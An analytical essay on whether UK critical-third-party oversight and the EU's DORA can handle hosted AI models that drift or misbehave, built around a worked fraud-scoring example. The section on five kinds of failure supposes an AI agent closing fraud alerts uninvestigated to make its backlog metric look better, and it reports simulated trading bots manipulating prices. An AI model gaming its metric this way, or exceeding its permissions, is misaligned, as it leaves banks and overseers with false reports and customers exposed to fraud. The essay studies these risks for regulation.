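# Can oversight of critical third parties handle AI models that misbehave without failing?

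## Critical third parties, and models that misbehave while still running

A critical third party is a supplier that regulators oversee directly because its failure could threaten the financial system. In the UK, HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers qualify. It usually acts on the advice of the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets and the treatment of customers. The Treasury had designated nine suppliers by November 2026, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the three European Supervisory Authorities have designated 19 "critical ICT third-party providers", according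 to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

Lawmakers wrote both regimes mainly with outages and cyber-attacks in mind. But an AI model that is online and has not been hacked can still give wrong answers or take actions that neither its developer nor its users intended. Rules about keeping services running are hard to apply to such behavioural failures.

### Why regulators oversee suppliers directly

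Before these regimes, a UK regulator who worried about a cloud company could act only through the banks that used it, by requiring each bank to have a proper contract, a plan for interruptions and a plan for leaving the provider. HM Treasury, in *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), explained that this left a gap because no single firm can manage the risk that comes from many firms depending on one supplier.

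Suppose twenty banks run their payments on the same cloud. Each has checked its contract and rehearsed its recovery, and each board has decided that it can tolerate a day's outage every few years. That may be sensible for any one bank, but all twenty will have their outage on the same day, which no board has agreed to or could prevent. A bank that pays for a second supplier protects itself but not the other nineteen.

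As of 2020, more than 65% of UK firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure. The Treasury pointed out that a supplier may know far more about its own systems than its customers do and have far more bargaining power, so a bank may be unable to get adequate assurances even about its own contract. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned that growing reliance on a few suppliers could increase risks to the financial system as a whole unless someone oversaw the suppliers directly.

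The three regulators later set out the theory in a joint supervisory statement, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024, SS6/24). They separate "micro vulnerabilities", which lie in one firm's own arrangements, from "macro vulnerabilities", which lie in the structure of the system. The system can remain fragile even if every firm deals properly with its micro vulnerabilities. The regulators accept that concentration sometimes makes firms more resilient, since a big cloud company may well run its machines better than a small bank would, so they don't treat it as bad in itself. The danger grows when the service is important, hard to replace and used by firms that matter to everyone else.

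Parliament gave the regulators their new powers in 2023. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. Banks remain fully responsible for their own arrangements. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. The difficulty with AI starts with deciding how far "resilience" applies to a service that is running but producing wrong results.

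### The outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had the kind of failure that the regulators had been worrying about. DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on, became unreachable at the company's data centres in Northern Virginia. The trouble began at 7:48 am London time, and the last of the main disruptions ended about fourteen and a half hours later.

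Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a small timing error between two copies of a program that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. One copy, running unusually slowly, wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other copy was clearing out old lists at that moment and deleted this one, even though it was now in use. This removed every address for the service in that region. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

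They found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 10:25 London time. By then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. Recovering that system and dealing with the knock-on effects took most of the remaining hours.

The failure was obvious to everyone. Halifax and Bank of Scotland publicly acknowledged the problem at 10:20, according to Payment Expert's (2025) running timeline, and public reports of trouble at Amazon peaked at around 15,000. Financial Institutions News lists Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the UK tax authority's website among those affected. Outside Britain, customers of the Australian bank ANZ had intermittent problems for much of the day, Retail Banker International reported, and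 US customers of Robinhood and Coinbase temporarily lost access to their investment accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *AWS outage highlights how RIAs can weather cloud failures* (2025).

Firms that kept live copies of their DynamoDB data in other Amazon regions could still reach those copies during the outage, though the copies lagged behind. But for about an hour and a half, some customers in every Amazon region could not query their data in Redshift, the company's data warehouse, because a defect made it depend on a login service in Virginia. A bank in London probably could not have discovered that defect in advance. Coyer and Alafriz (2025) reported in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that contracts and insurance give little relief in an outage this wide, and that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms.

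The UK rules were in force that day, but the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties. Two weeks later Lucy Rigby, the minister responsible, told MPs that existing monitoring was good but that the new regime existed because "something more is needed" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

### How a hosted model reaches a bank

Banks that use large AI models usually don't own them. A developer trains the model, and then either the developer or a cloud company runs it on its own machines, which is called serving or hosting the model. The bank's software sends the model a request, such as a payment record with an instruction to rate the risk of fraud, and receives an answer. For example, Rigby told the committee that HSBC has been running an AI pilot with Google to help detect financial crime. Firms commonly rely on outside suppliers for important work too. *Third-party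 AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey finding that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as most important.

The supplier can change what stands behind the network address. It may bring in a new version of the model, alter the instructions or filters around it, or move it to different hardware. Some suppliers let a customer stay on a fixed version for a while, but sooner or later they retire it. (A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines avoids this, and takes on the work of running it.)

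So knowledge of the model's behaviour is split among several companies. The developer knows what it changed but rarely learns which payments turned out to be fraudulent. The bank eventually learns which ones were, but may not know that the model changed. A cloud company between them can see that its machines are running and answering promptly, but this doesn't show whether the answers are good.

### Five kinds of failure

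Take a bank that sends every outgoing payment to a hosted model for a fraud score.

In an outage, no score comes back. Payments pile up, or the bank lets them through unchecked, and its staff know within minutes.

In a security breach, an intruder at the supplier copies the payment records or tampers with the system. The breach may stay hidden for weeks, but there is an adversary to find, and banks and suppliers both employ people to look for one. SS6/24 contains a similar example, a cyber-attack on a supplier that holds firms' data, and the regulators add that firms might then struggle to be sure that the data they got back was sound.

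Silent drift is a change in a model's behaviour or quality that triggers no alarm. For example, a bank's supplier might introduce a version that is better at most things but worse at recognising one type of scam. Scores would keep arriving in the right format at the usual speed. Losses would creep up, and the bank's analysts might well blame cleverer criminals. In SS6/24, the regulators mention "model drift" and use IBM's definition, in which an unchanged model performs worse because the data, or the relationship between inputs and outputs, has changed. With a hosted model, the supplier can also change the model or introduce a fault in the software that serves it, and the customer sees much the same thing in each case.

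Correlated errors are mistakes that many users make together because they rely on the same model, or on models that fail alike. Suppose twenty banks use the fraud model and all miss the same new scam. Each bank sees a modest rise in its own losses, and only someone who could compare all the banks' figures would suspect a single cause. Correlated errors can develop faster in markets. The regulators' example in SS6/24 is a group of firms that rely on one supplier's AI model and end up herding, or crowding into the same trades. A sharp price move would be visible at once, but the shared model behind it might not be.

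The fifth kind is misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Suppose the bank now lets the model act as well as score, and has it work through a backlog of fraud alerts. The bank judges the model by how quickly the backlog shrinks, and the model starts closing alerts without investigating them. It is no slower or less capable than before, and the one figure managers watch is improving, so they won't find out until somebody reopens a closed case.

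Real examples can fit more than one category. A Wharton School study, which the *Financial Times* covered and 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), simulated AI programs trading with one another. Even without communicating, the programs could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. This looks like misalignment when judged against what their owners wanted, but it also looks like a correlated failure because the harm required several programs at once.

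One incident can also involve several kinds of failure. If a supplier shared by many banks sends out a bad update, each bank has silent drift and the system has correlated errors. Stopping one failure can also cause another. UK Finance, the banking trade body, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, just as a compromise at the supplier could.

The AWS outage included a small behavioural failure that involved no AI. Amazon's customer support site switched to another region, as planned. The site relied on a separate system for account information, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass that system when a request failed, but had not prepared for the system returning invalid data. The system did return invalid data, and the support site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours during the outage.

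### Four questions to ask of any failure

How much would oversight of the supplier help in a given case? It depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Would the failure count as a reportable incident? A supplier's duty to report begins only when an event meets a legal definition. The UK definition of disruption extends to a service "not performing as intended", while the EU's definition of an incident turns on security.
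2. Who would notice? It might be the supplier, the bank, a regulator, the public or nobody.
3. Would the required testing have exposed it? A supplier may have to show that it can cope with a severe but plausible disruption, and the result depends on what the test measures.
4. Would the required remedy end the harm? For most technology failures the remedy is to get the service back.

The October outage does fairly well on all four. Had AWS been under the regime, the loss of a service used by several large banks would have been easy to notice and an obvious candidate for a report. Testing is the weakest point, because rehearsing the loss of a data centre would not necessarily have uncovered the flaw in the address program, and Amazon only began building tests for the recovery of its server-management system after that recovery had gone badly. Restoring the service was the right remedy, because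 the disruption ended once the service was back and the backlogs had cleared.

The drifting fraud model is harder to handle at each step. A slow loss of accuracy has no obvious point at which it becomes serious enough to report. The bank is the most likely to notice, perhaps weeks later, and it would still have to work out that the model was the cause. A drill that cuts off the service and times its return doesn't measure the quality of the scores. To measure that, somebody has to run known frauds through the model and count how many it catches, then repeat the test after every change. Restarting the service brings back the same faulty version. Returning to the previous version would stop new mistakes, provided the supplier still offers it, but customers may never recover the money they have already sent to fraudsters.

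## The UK rules: a service "not performing as intended"

Whether a UK supplier must report a drifting fraud model depends on a statute, binding rules and guidance. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives the regulators their powers. In November 2024, each of the three regulators used those powers to issue its own binding rules, with identical effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority's version is in the *PRA Rulebook* (2024). All three regulators explain how they expect suppliers to comply in the Bank of England's SS6/24. In that guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement, while "should" marks an expectation that a supplier may be able to meet in several ways. If the guidance conflicts with the rules, the rules prevail. This matters for AI because the binding definition of disruption is wide, and much of what narrows it in practice is guidance.

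### What counts as disruption

Under the rules, disruption to a systemic third party service includes complete or partial failure or unavailability, any drop in quality, and "the service not performing as intended as a whole or in part". A fraud model that answers every request on time but misses twice as many frauds as before is still available, but its quality has fallen and part of the service isn't performing as intended. The word "includes" leaves the list open, and the regulators want suppliers to interpret it in light of the regime's purpose, which is to manage risks to the stability of the financial system and to confidence in it.

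The regulators seem to have had AI models in mind. SS6/24 gives the example of many firms relying on one supplier's model, and says that if the model "begins not operating as intended", the consequences would be widespread and could undermine the system's stability. The phrase is almost the same as the one in the definition of disruption. Within 12 months of designation, each supplier must also map the resources it uses to deliver each systemic service and how those resources depend on one another. The regulators list AI and machine-learning models among the resources a supplier might record. Such a map would show a regulator that a payments service depends on a particular model, but not how well the model works.

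The paragraph about shared models imposes no duty of its own. It belongs to a part of the guidance that the regulators expect suppliers to use when interpreting their duties. The regulators added this part after consulting on a draft, and they explain why in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), their response to 62 replies. Technology suppliers had shown that they did not fully understand how disruption to their services could harm the financial system.

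The draft definition of disruption covered every service that a critical third party provides to financial firms. After one respondent called this too broad, the regulators limited it to systemic services, meaning those whose failure or disruption could threaten stability or confidence. If a supplier offers a specialist model to a handful of small lenders, that model could get much worse without causing any "disruption" in the legal sense. But a model needn't be a systemic service itself to come within the rules. The regulators expect a supplier to treat anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service as in scope, so a fraud model built into a large payments service would probably qualify.

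The rules also don't settle whose intention counts. The answer is fairly simple if a supplier sells a fraud-scoring product with a stated detection rate. It is harder if the supplier sells a general-purpose model and a bank writes the instructions that turn it into a fraud checker. The supplier can then argue that the model is doing what it was sold to do, and that how well it detects fraud is the bank's responsibility. The regulators give this argument some support in SS6/24. They accept that contracts often divide responsibility between supplier and customer, and they don't expect suppliers to take on duties that clearly fall to customers. However, they point out that such a contract covers only two parties and doesn't account for the combined effect on many customers.

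The definition also misses harm caused by a service that works exactly as designed. If a shared model leads every bank to sell the same asset at the same moment, the service may not have failed, become unavailable, lost quality or departed from what anyone intended.

### When a supplier has to report

Not every disruption is reportable. A supplier must report what the rules call a "CTP operational incident", which is a single event or a series of linked events. It has to cause serious disruption to a systemic service, or else affect the supplier's operations in a way that does or may seriously harm assets belonging to firms. (The harm must be to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of those assets, and the supplier must have access to them because of the service.)

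The supplier sends its first report to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable. The report describes the disruption, gives the cause if known and estimates how long recovery will take. The supplier sends updates when circumstances change significantly, and the regulators normally expect a final report within 30 working days of the incident's resolution. Their guidance mentions a service "not performing as intended" as something the first report might describe. If a model drifts, the copy sent to the banks may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it would prompt every bank's fraud team to look at the model.

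Some drift is hard to describe as an event, though. When accuracy falls after a supplier installs a new version, the supplier can point to the installation as the event. But an unchanged model can also slowly get worse at catching fraud because criminals change their methods, even though nothing in particular has happened at the supplier. A lawyer might argue that thousands of missed frauds are a series of linked events, but the supplier could reasonably disagree.

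The part of the definition about assets mainly covers events such as cyber-attacks, in which the service may keep running while an intruder reads or alters customers' data. It could sometimes also cover a model's behaviour, because the rules count data, information and finances as assets. A model that only returns scores probably doesn't harm any of the bank's assets that the supplier can access. But if the bank lets the model close cases in the bank's records, wrongly closed cases might count as damage to the integrity of those records. The supplier could object that the regulators take their definition of "integrity" from a glossary of cyber-security terms.

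Under SS6/24, suppliers have to report only incidents that have had an actual impact. They include aggregate data on near misses, with any trends and lessons, in their annual self-assessment to the regulators. Suppose a supplier releases an update, finds an hour later that it catches far fewer frauds, and withdraws it before much money is lost. The regulators may learn of this only as part of an annual total. However, the regulators expect earlier warning if an incident is highly likely to become reportable imminently or in the short term.

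A separate rule, which looks wider, requires a supplier to notify the regulators immediately of any actual or potential circumstance that could seriously harm its ability to deliver a systemic service. A supplier that knew its model was getting worse might have to give notice even before serious harm occurred. But the rule's examples are lawsuits, sanctions, financial difficulty and criminal proceedings, so a supplier's lawyers might not think of accuracy when they read it. The rule also gives banks no right to a copy of the notice.

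### How bad is "serious"?

In most cases of drift, the decision to report will probably depend on whether the disruption is serious. In SS6/24, the regulators say that a supplier should treat disruption as serious if it exceeds the maximum tolerable level of disruption, which the supplier sets for each systemic service.

A disruption can be serious without exceeding the limit. Suppliers may set a stricter threshold for reporting, and they should consider how their own staff have classified the incident and whether it needs urgent action or senior managers' attention. The regulators give the example of a supplier that has already reported an incident and must send an update because the disruption has since passed the limit. But the limit is the only clear threshold. Below it, the supplier has to judge whether an incident is serious, and its staff may have little reason to think so when every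 dashboard shows the service running.

The binding rule requires only that the limit be "appropriate". In guidance, the regulators describe it as the timeframe, and other metrics if appropriate, within which the impact of "not resuming" the service would become unacceptable. The supplier picks the metrics, but should include at least one based on time and consider others "if appropriate". So a supplier could set a single limit of four hours without service, provided that it had considered other metrics and decided that it didn't need them.

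This language assumes that something has stopped. Engineers can say when a payment system has resumed and how long it took. It is harder to say when a model that makes worse decisions has "resumed", unless somebody has already defined how good its decisions should be. The regulators' other advice on setting the limit also suits outages. For example, they advise a supplier that can switch to a backup site to check whether the site could handle a sudden rise in demand.

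The draft guidance had linked suppliers' limits more closely to the needs of banks. Each bank already sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it could accept to an important business service such as payments. The regulators had proposed that suppliers take these tolerances into account and, as far as possible, make their own limits compatible with them. Several respondents said this might be impossible, because banks set different tolerances for similar services and a supplier may not know which of a bank's services depend on it. Some also worried about the burden on banks and the confidential details they might have to disclose. One suggested that the regulators could instead give each supplier an anonymised figure for the lowest tolerance its service supported.

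The regulators dropped the proposed link, according to the Bank of England's policy statement. Suppliers should now encourage banks to say which services matter most and what recovery times they expect, and suppliers must tell banks what limit they have set for themselves. This seems a sensible compromise for outages, since a bank that has set itself a two-hour limit can plan for the difference if its supplier's limit is four hours. It helps less with a fraud model. The bank knows how much missed fraud it can bear, but the supplier may not, and they won't necessarily discuss it when they talk about recovery times.

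### Powers that don't depend on an incident

The regulators have other ways to find out about a model's behaviour, and several of them apply before anything serious has happened.

Requirement 5, on change management, is the most relevant to a bad update. Before a supplier makes any change to a systemic service, it must assess the risks and then record, test, verify and approve the change. In the guidance, the regulators add that the supplier should plan how to respond if the change causes an incident, perhaps by reversing it, and should keep monitoring for an appropriate period afterwards. It should also consider whether customers need to know about the change and its likely effects. A regulator could therefore ask for the test results for a new version of a model, the name of whoever approved it and the plan for returning to the previous version.

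It is less clear what the tests must measure. Requirement 5 aims to manage the "resilience" of a change and to minimise the risk of a reportable incident. A supplier could check only that the new version handles heavy traffic and responds quickly, and say that it had tested the change. The regulators could reasonably object by pointing to their policy statement. It draws lessons from recent failures at technology suppliers, including the CrowdStrike outage, and one is that suppliers should take reasonable steps to ensure that products and updates are adequate before releasing them. A fraud model that misses twice as much fraud arguably isn't adequate. But Requirement 5 helps little when the model stays the same and criminals change their tactics. The supplier's general duty to identify and monitor risks would still apply, but that duty is much vaguer.

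Fundamental Rule 6 requires suppliers to be open with the regulators and to disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to be told. It is the only one of the six Fundamental Rules that covers all of a supplier's services to financial firms, systemic or not. One respondent to the consultation wanted the regulators to delete the disclosure duty, arguing that suppliers would struggle to know what to disclose. The regulators kept it and listed examples, including planned major changes, changes in a service's risk profile and anything that could seriously damage the supplier's reputation. A known loss of accuracy in a widely used model could fit more than one of these examples, but the rule doesn't help with a loss the supplier hasn't noticed.

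Suppliers must also have procedures for giving banks sufficient and timely information to manage the risks of using a systemic service. According to Bank of England guidance, this should mean "transparency by default", and suppliers should send time-sensitive news about a new problem as soon as practicable. The duty has no threshold of seriousness, so a supplier that found a drop in accuracy but judged it too small to report as an incident might still have to tell its customers.

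The self-assessment gives the regulators a broader but slower view. A supplier must submit its first within three months of designation and another every year, each setting out how it manages risks, changes and incidents. The regulators ask for a balanced account and warn against an excessive "good news culture". Banks receive the annual versions, with confidential parts removed. The required contents do not include a model's error rate, and a problem that arises just after one assessment might not appear until the next.

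Under the Act, regulators may at any time require a supplier, or other companies in its group, to hand over any information or documents reasonably required for their oversight. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) lists what they may request regularly, including availability figures, audit reports, some internal committee papers and data on near misses. The list doesn't mention accuracy, but it is open, so regulators could add it. They may also ask about a service that isn't yet systemic but could become so because firms are adopting it rapidly, as is the case with many AI products.

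This power is weaker if a cloud company hosts a model that an unrelated company developed. The developer knows what it changed, but usually won't belong to the cloud company's group. If the developer is essential to a systemic service, the cloud company must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the developer cooperates and gives the regulators access to relevant information. This duty falls on the cloud company, and a developer with enough bargaining power might resist.

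A regulator can have the model tested directly by commissioning a "skilled person", an independent expert who reports on a question the regulator sets. The regulator can appoint the expert or require the supplier to do so. The supplier must give all reasonable help, and the contract must allow the expert to share findings with the regulators despite any duty of confidentiality. The regulators can also ask for source data, working papers and drafts. For example, an expert could run the same known frauds through the old and new versions of a model and count how many each version misses. The regulators don't need to suspect wrongdoing first, but they decided against requiring routine independent checks of every supplier, so a regulator needs some reason to commission a review.

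Finally, section 312N of the Act lets a regulator direct a supplier to do something, or to stop doing it, if this seems "necessary or expedient" for advancing one of the regulator's objectives. The regulator can do this even if there has been no incident or broken rule. It could make a supplier restore an earlier version of a model, keep an old version available for longer, warn its customers or start measuring errors. The regulator must consult the other two regulators first, give written reasons and hear the supplier's response, but the direction can take effect immediately if necessary. The supplier can challenge the direction before a tribunal.

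The FCA's objectives include protecting consumers, so on the wording of the Act it could order a supplier to fix a fraud model even if the losses posed no threat to financial stability. But the Act protects a supplier from damages for obeying a direction only if the regulator gave the direction to deal with a threat to the stability or integrity of the financial system. If the FCA ordered a supplier to withdraw a new version solely to protect bank customers, the supplier might therefore be liable to other clients who preferred that version.

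If a supplier breaks the rules, a regulator can publicly censure it, attach conditions to its services or ban it from serving financial firms. But the regulator may use conditions or bans only if satisfied that they won't threaten financial stability, and banning a fraud model that twenty banks rely on might well threaten it. This part of the Act doesn't provide for fines. Two respondents wanted the regulators to hold suppliers' executives personally accountable, as they do with senior bankers, but the regulators replied that they had no legal power to do this.

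### A fraud model that misses twice as much

Suppose the twenty banks sharing a fraud model face a combined £5 million of attempted fraud a day. The model normally misses a fifth of it, so criminals get £1 million. One night the supplier installs a new version that misses two-fifths, and the daily loss rises to £2 million. The model has no downtime and responds as quickly as before. Assume the Treasury has designated the supplier and the fraud service is systemic.

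The extra loss averages £50,000 a day for each bank. Some of it won't appear for weeks, because victims take time to realise what has happened and banks take time to confirm it.

If the supplier's limit is two hours without service, the model comes nowhere near it. The fall in quality counts as disruption, but it is reportable only if the supplier decides it was serious for some other reason. The supplier's incident team probably classifies problems by how long a service is down and how many requests fail, and both figures are zero. Even if an engineer noticed the fall in accuracy, the supplier could plausibly argue that it was minor. The drop might then appear in the annual self-assessment as part of a total, if anyone had recorded it.

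Now suppose the supplier adds a measure of errors. Every night it runs the model on 2,000 past frauds chosen at random from its archive. The old version misses about 400, and chance typically moves this number by around 18 in either direction. The supplier sets the limit at 600 misses on two nights running, well outside the normal variation. The new version misses about 800, so by the second night the supplier knows it has passed its limit and has to tell the regulators and all twenty banks. If it has followed the guidance on changes, it also has a plan for restoring the old version. The extra fraud comes to about £2 million.

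That test would miss the problem if the cause were a new type of scam, because the archive contains no examples of it. The nightly result would stay at around 400 while real losses doubled. To catch this, the supplier would need the banks to tell it which payments had turned out to be fraudulent. If that took a month, the criminals would have gained about £30 million by then.

| What the supplier's limit covers | A bad update | A new type of scam |
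|---|---|---|
| Time without service | Never breached | Never breached |
| Time without service, and misses among archived frauds | Breached on the second night, after about £2 million of extra fraud | Never breached |
| Time without service, and misses among frauds that banks later confirm | Breached after about a month and £30 million of extra fraud | Breached after about a month and £30 million of extra fraud |

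A supplier could combine the two error measures and get the benefits of both. It can run the archive test alone, but it needs the banks' help to count confirmed frauds. The regulators say that the regime places no additional requirements on banks, so this would have to come from contracts or goodwill. (Banks do have an obvious interest in helping, since they want better scores.)

The choice of threshold also matters. A model that drifted from missing 20% of fraud to missing 29% would stay just inside the supplier's limit of 600 out of 2,000, yet the banks' customers would lose an extra £450,000 a day, or about £160 million a year.

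### Do the rules need rewriting?

The existing text is arguably enough, because it already covers bad outputs in plain words. The regulators deliberately wrote rules about outcomes rather than particular technologies, and most respondents welcomed this. Their example of a shared AI model makes it hard for a supplier to claim that "disruption" refers only to outages. The binding rule also requires an "appropriate" limit, and a limit that measures only downtime is a poor fit for a service that banks buy for its judgement. The regulators have said they will look closely at how suppliers set their limits. After each annual review, they write to the supplier about their main concerns and the action they want. They could use that letter to ask an AI supplier to add a measure of errors, and direct it to do so if it refused.

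The opposing case is that the regime leaves too many of these decisions to the supplier, which chooses the limit, the metrics and the internal classification of incidents. Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep all of these simple. During the consultation they wanted to minimise compliance costs and have the regulators rely as much as possible on existing certificates and tests. Broad powers don't solve this, because a regulator that can order a supplier to restore an earlier model still has to learn that the new one is worse, and most of the information it plans to collect on a regular basis is about availability and incidents.

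Missed fraud might also never be serious enough, because the regime exists to protect the financial system and a large bank can easily absorb £50,000 a day. A loss of confidence is the more likely danger. In SS6/24 the regulators identify it as the most likely way for an operational failure to cause financial instability, and customers might well be alarmed to learn that fraud checks at twenty banks had all got worse together. One respondent wanted to remove confidence from the definition of a systemic service because it was too subjective, but the regulators refused, partly because the Act mentions it. A supplier deciding whether to report a fall in accuracy would therefore have to guess how the public might react if it found out.

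The argument that the existing wording covers a badly performing model seems stronger, because the definition and the guidance would support a regulator who treated one as a disruption, and the regulator would have the power to act. The practical objections are harder to answer, because a rise in missed fraud, unlike an outage, has to be measured to be noticed. The regulators could require that measurement without new legislation by refusing to accept a limit based only on time for any service whose main product is a judgement. They would then have to agree with each supplier how many mistakes are too many, and persuade the banks to share the confirmed cases needed to count them.

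## The EU's DORA: incidents defined by security

DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, has applied since January 2025. A shorter part of it gives EU authorities direct oversight of the most important suppliers, but most of its duties fall on financial firms, which must manage technology risk, test their systems, report serious incidents and put certain terms in their contracts with suppliers. So when a fraud-detection model hosted by a supplier gets worse, the bank has to work out whether it has an "ICT-related incident" to report. The definition depends on whether something has compromised the security of a computer system, and a model can give bad answers on a secure system.

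### How a supplier gets onto the list

DORA (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services, showing which ones support a "critical or important function", such as payments. ICT services include digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, a definition that almost certainly covers a hosted AI model.

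The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use these registers to identify critical suppliers. Article 31 requires them to consider how badly a large-scale operational failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. This includes indirect reliance through subcontracting, as when banks use a developer's model through a cloud company.

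An AI developer could meet these criteria simply because its outages would do so much harm. The authorities wouldn't have to show that its models might misbehave.

The European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025, after notifying each company and giving it a chance to respond, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities markets authority. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the data-centre company Equinix, as well as telecoms and consulting firms. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* notes that the list omits some companies behind major disruptions, including CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024, and Cloudflare, which had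 an outage lasting several hours on the day the authorities published the list.

Anthropic and OpenAI weren't on the list in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The authorities must update the list every year. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, also indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Article 31 also lets any supplier apply for designation and gives the authorities six months to decide.

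Until then, EU overseers can reach these developers mainly through the cloud companies that host their models. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* suggests that overseers might monitor companies further down the supply chain by checking how the 19 manage their subcontractors. The regulation also lets each member state monitor a supplier that isn't on the EU list but matters nationally.

### Does a wrong answer compromise security?

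Article 3 defines an ICT-related incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan. It must compromise the security of network and information systems, and it must also harm the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

DORA takes its definition of "security" from Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), the EU's general cybersecurity law. NIS2 defines security as a system's ability to resist any event that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services the system offers. The event needn't be an attack. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a timing error, but it would count because it made a service unavailable.

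The fraud model's new version misses two-fifths of attempted fraud, up from one-fifth. The bank didn't plan this, and its customers are less well protected, so the main doubt is whether the security condition is met.

On a narrow reading, nothing has compromised security. The payment records are intact and private, the service is available, and the scores come from the supplier's model and haven't been tampered with, though they are worse predictions. The definition supports this reading by requiring both conditions, which means harm to the bank's services isn't enough by itself.

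A broader reading relies on the word "integrity". NIS2 protects the integrity of services as well as data, and a lawyer could argue that a fraud-checking service loses its integrity when it stops checking properly. Two definitions in other parts of DORA give this some support. "Digital operational resilience" includes the quality of financial services as well as their continued provision, and "ICT risk" extends to the security of tools, processes and services. On this view, it would be odd if firms had to manage a risk but never had to report it when it materialised.

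The narrow reading seems more convincing for an ordinary bad update, largely because a second definition in the same article doesn't require that anything has compromised security. It defines an "operational or security payment-related incident" as an unplanned event, "whether ICT-related or not", that harms payment-related data or services. The legislators evidently knew how to cover other kinds of failure but did so only for payments.

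This second definition may bring the fraud model back within the rules. Banks, payment institutions and electronic money institutions must report major payment-related incidents in the same way as major ICT-related ones. A bank could object that all the payments went through as customers instructed and that fraud screening isn't a payment service. Its supervisor could reply that customers reasonably regard the screening as part of the service. But an insurer whose model wrongly rejects claims, or a fund manager whose model makes bad trades, has only the security-based definition to consider.

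| What goes wrong | ICT-related incident? | Payment-related incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes the fraud model's instructions | Yes, if data or services suffer | Yes, if payments suffer |
| A fault in the supplier's software garbles the scores | Probably, because the data has lost its integrity | Probably |
| The supplier's own update makes the model miss more fraud | Doubtful | Arguable |
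| Criminals invent a scam that the model doesn't recognise | Very doubtful | Arguable, but hard to describe as an event |
| A model closes fraud alerts without investigating them | Arguable, especially if it exceeds its permissions or falsifies records | Arguable |

A firm must report an incident only if it is "major". For an ICT-related incident, that means a high adverse impact on the systems that support critical or important functions. A supplier or bank could again say that the systems are fine and only the predictions are poor. For a payment-related incident, the impact must be on the payment services. Firms judge severity by the customers and transactions affected, the incident's duration and geographical spread, any loss of data, the importance of the services and the cost. A model that let through extra fraud for a month could be severe by several of these measures, but the firm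 would assess them only if it had already recognised an incident.

### Banks do the reporting

The bank sends its national supervisor an initial notification, an intermediate report when the situation changes significantly, and a final report once it has found the root cause and knows the actual impact. DORA therefore puts the reporting duty on the bank, which is best placed to count the missed frauds but may not know that the model changed.

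Contracts can help with this. Article 30 requires contracts for services that support critical or important functions to include "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". The supplier must also tell the bank about any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. Suppose a contract promises that the model will catch at least 75% of a fixed sample of known frauds. If the old version catches 80% and the new one 60%, the supplier would have to warn the bank even if neither considered the drop an incident. But DORA doesn't specify which targets to use. A contract that covers only availability and response time would never trigger a warning about accuracy, and a small bank may struggle to negotiate better terms.

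DORA also requires a bank's board to have a way to learn about planned material changes at its suppliers and how those changes could affect critical functions. Replacing the fraud model could well be such a change, although a supplier that often releases new versions may consider each one routine.

National supervisors pass details of major incidents to the European authorities, which assess whether supervisors in other countries need to know. If ten banks in five countries reported the same fault, the authorities could compare the reports and notice that the banks shared a supplier, but they can't compare faults that no bank reports. The authorities already compare reported incidents, and their first annual report attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

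### What a Lead Overseer can do

Each critical provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three European authorities is responsible for the largest share of the assets held by the provider's financial customers. In 2026 the authorities started with about 30 supervisors for the 19 providers, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers*. National authorities also contribute staff to the examination teams.

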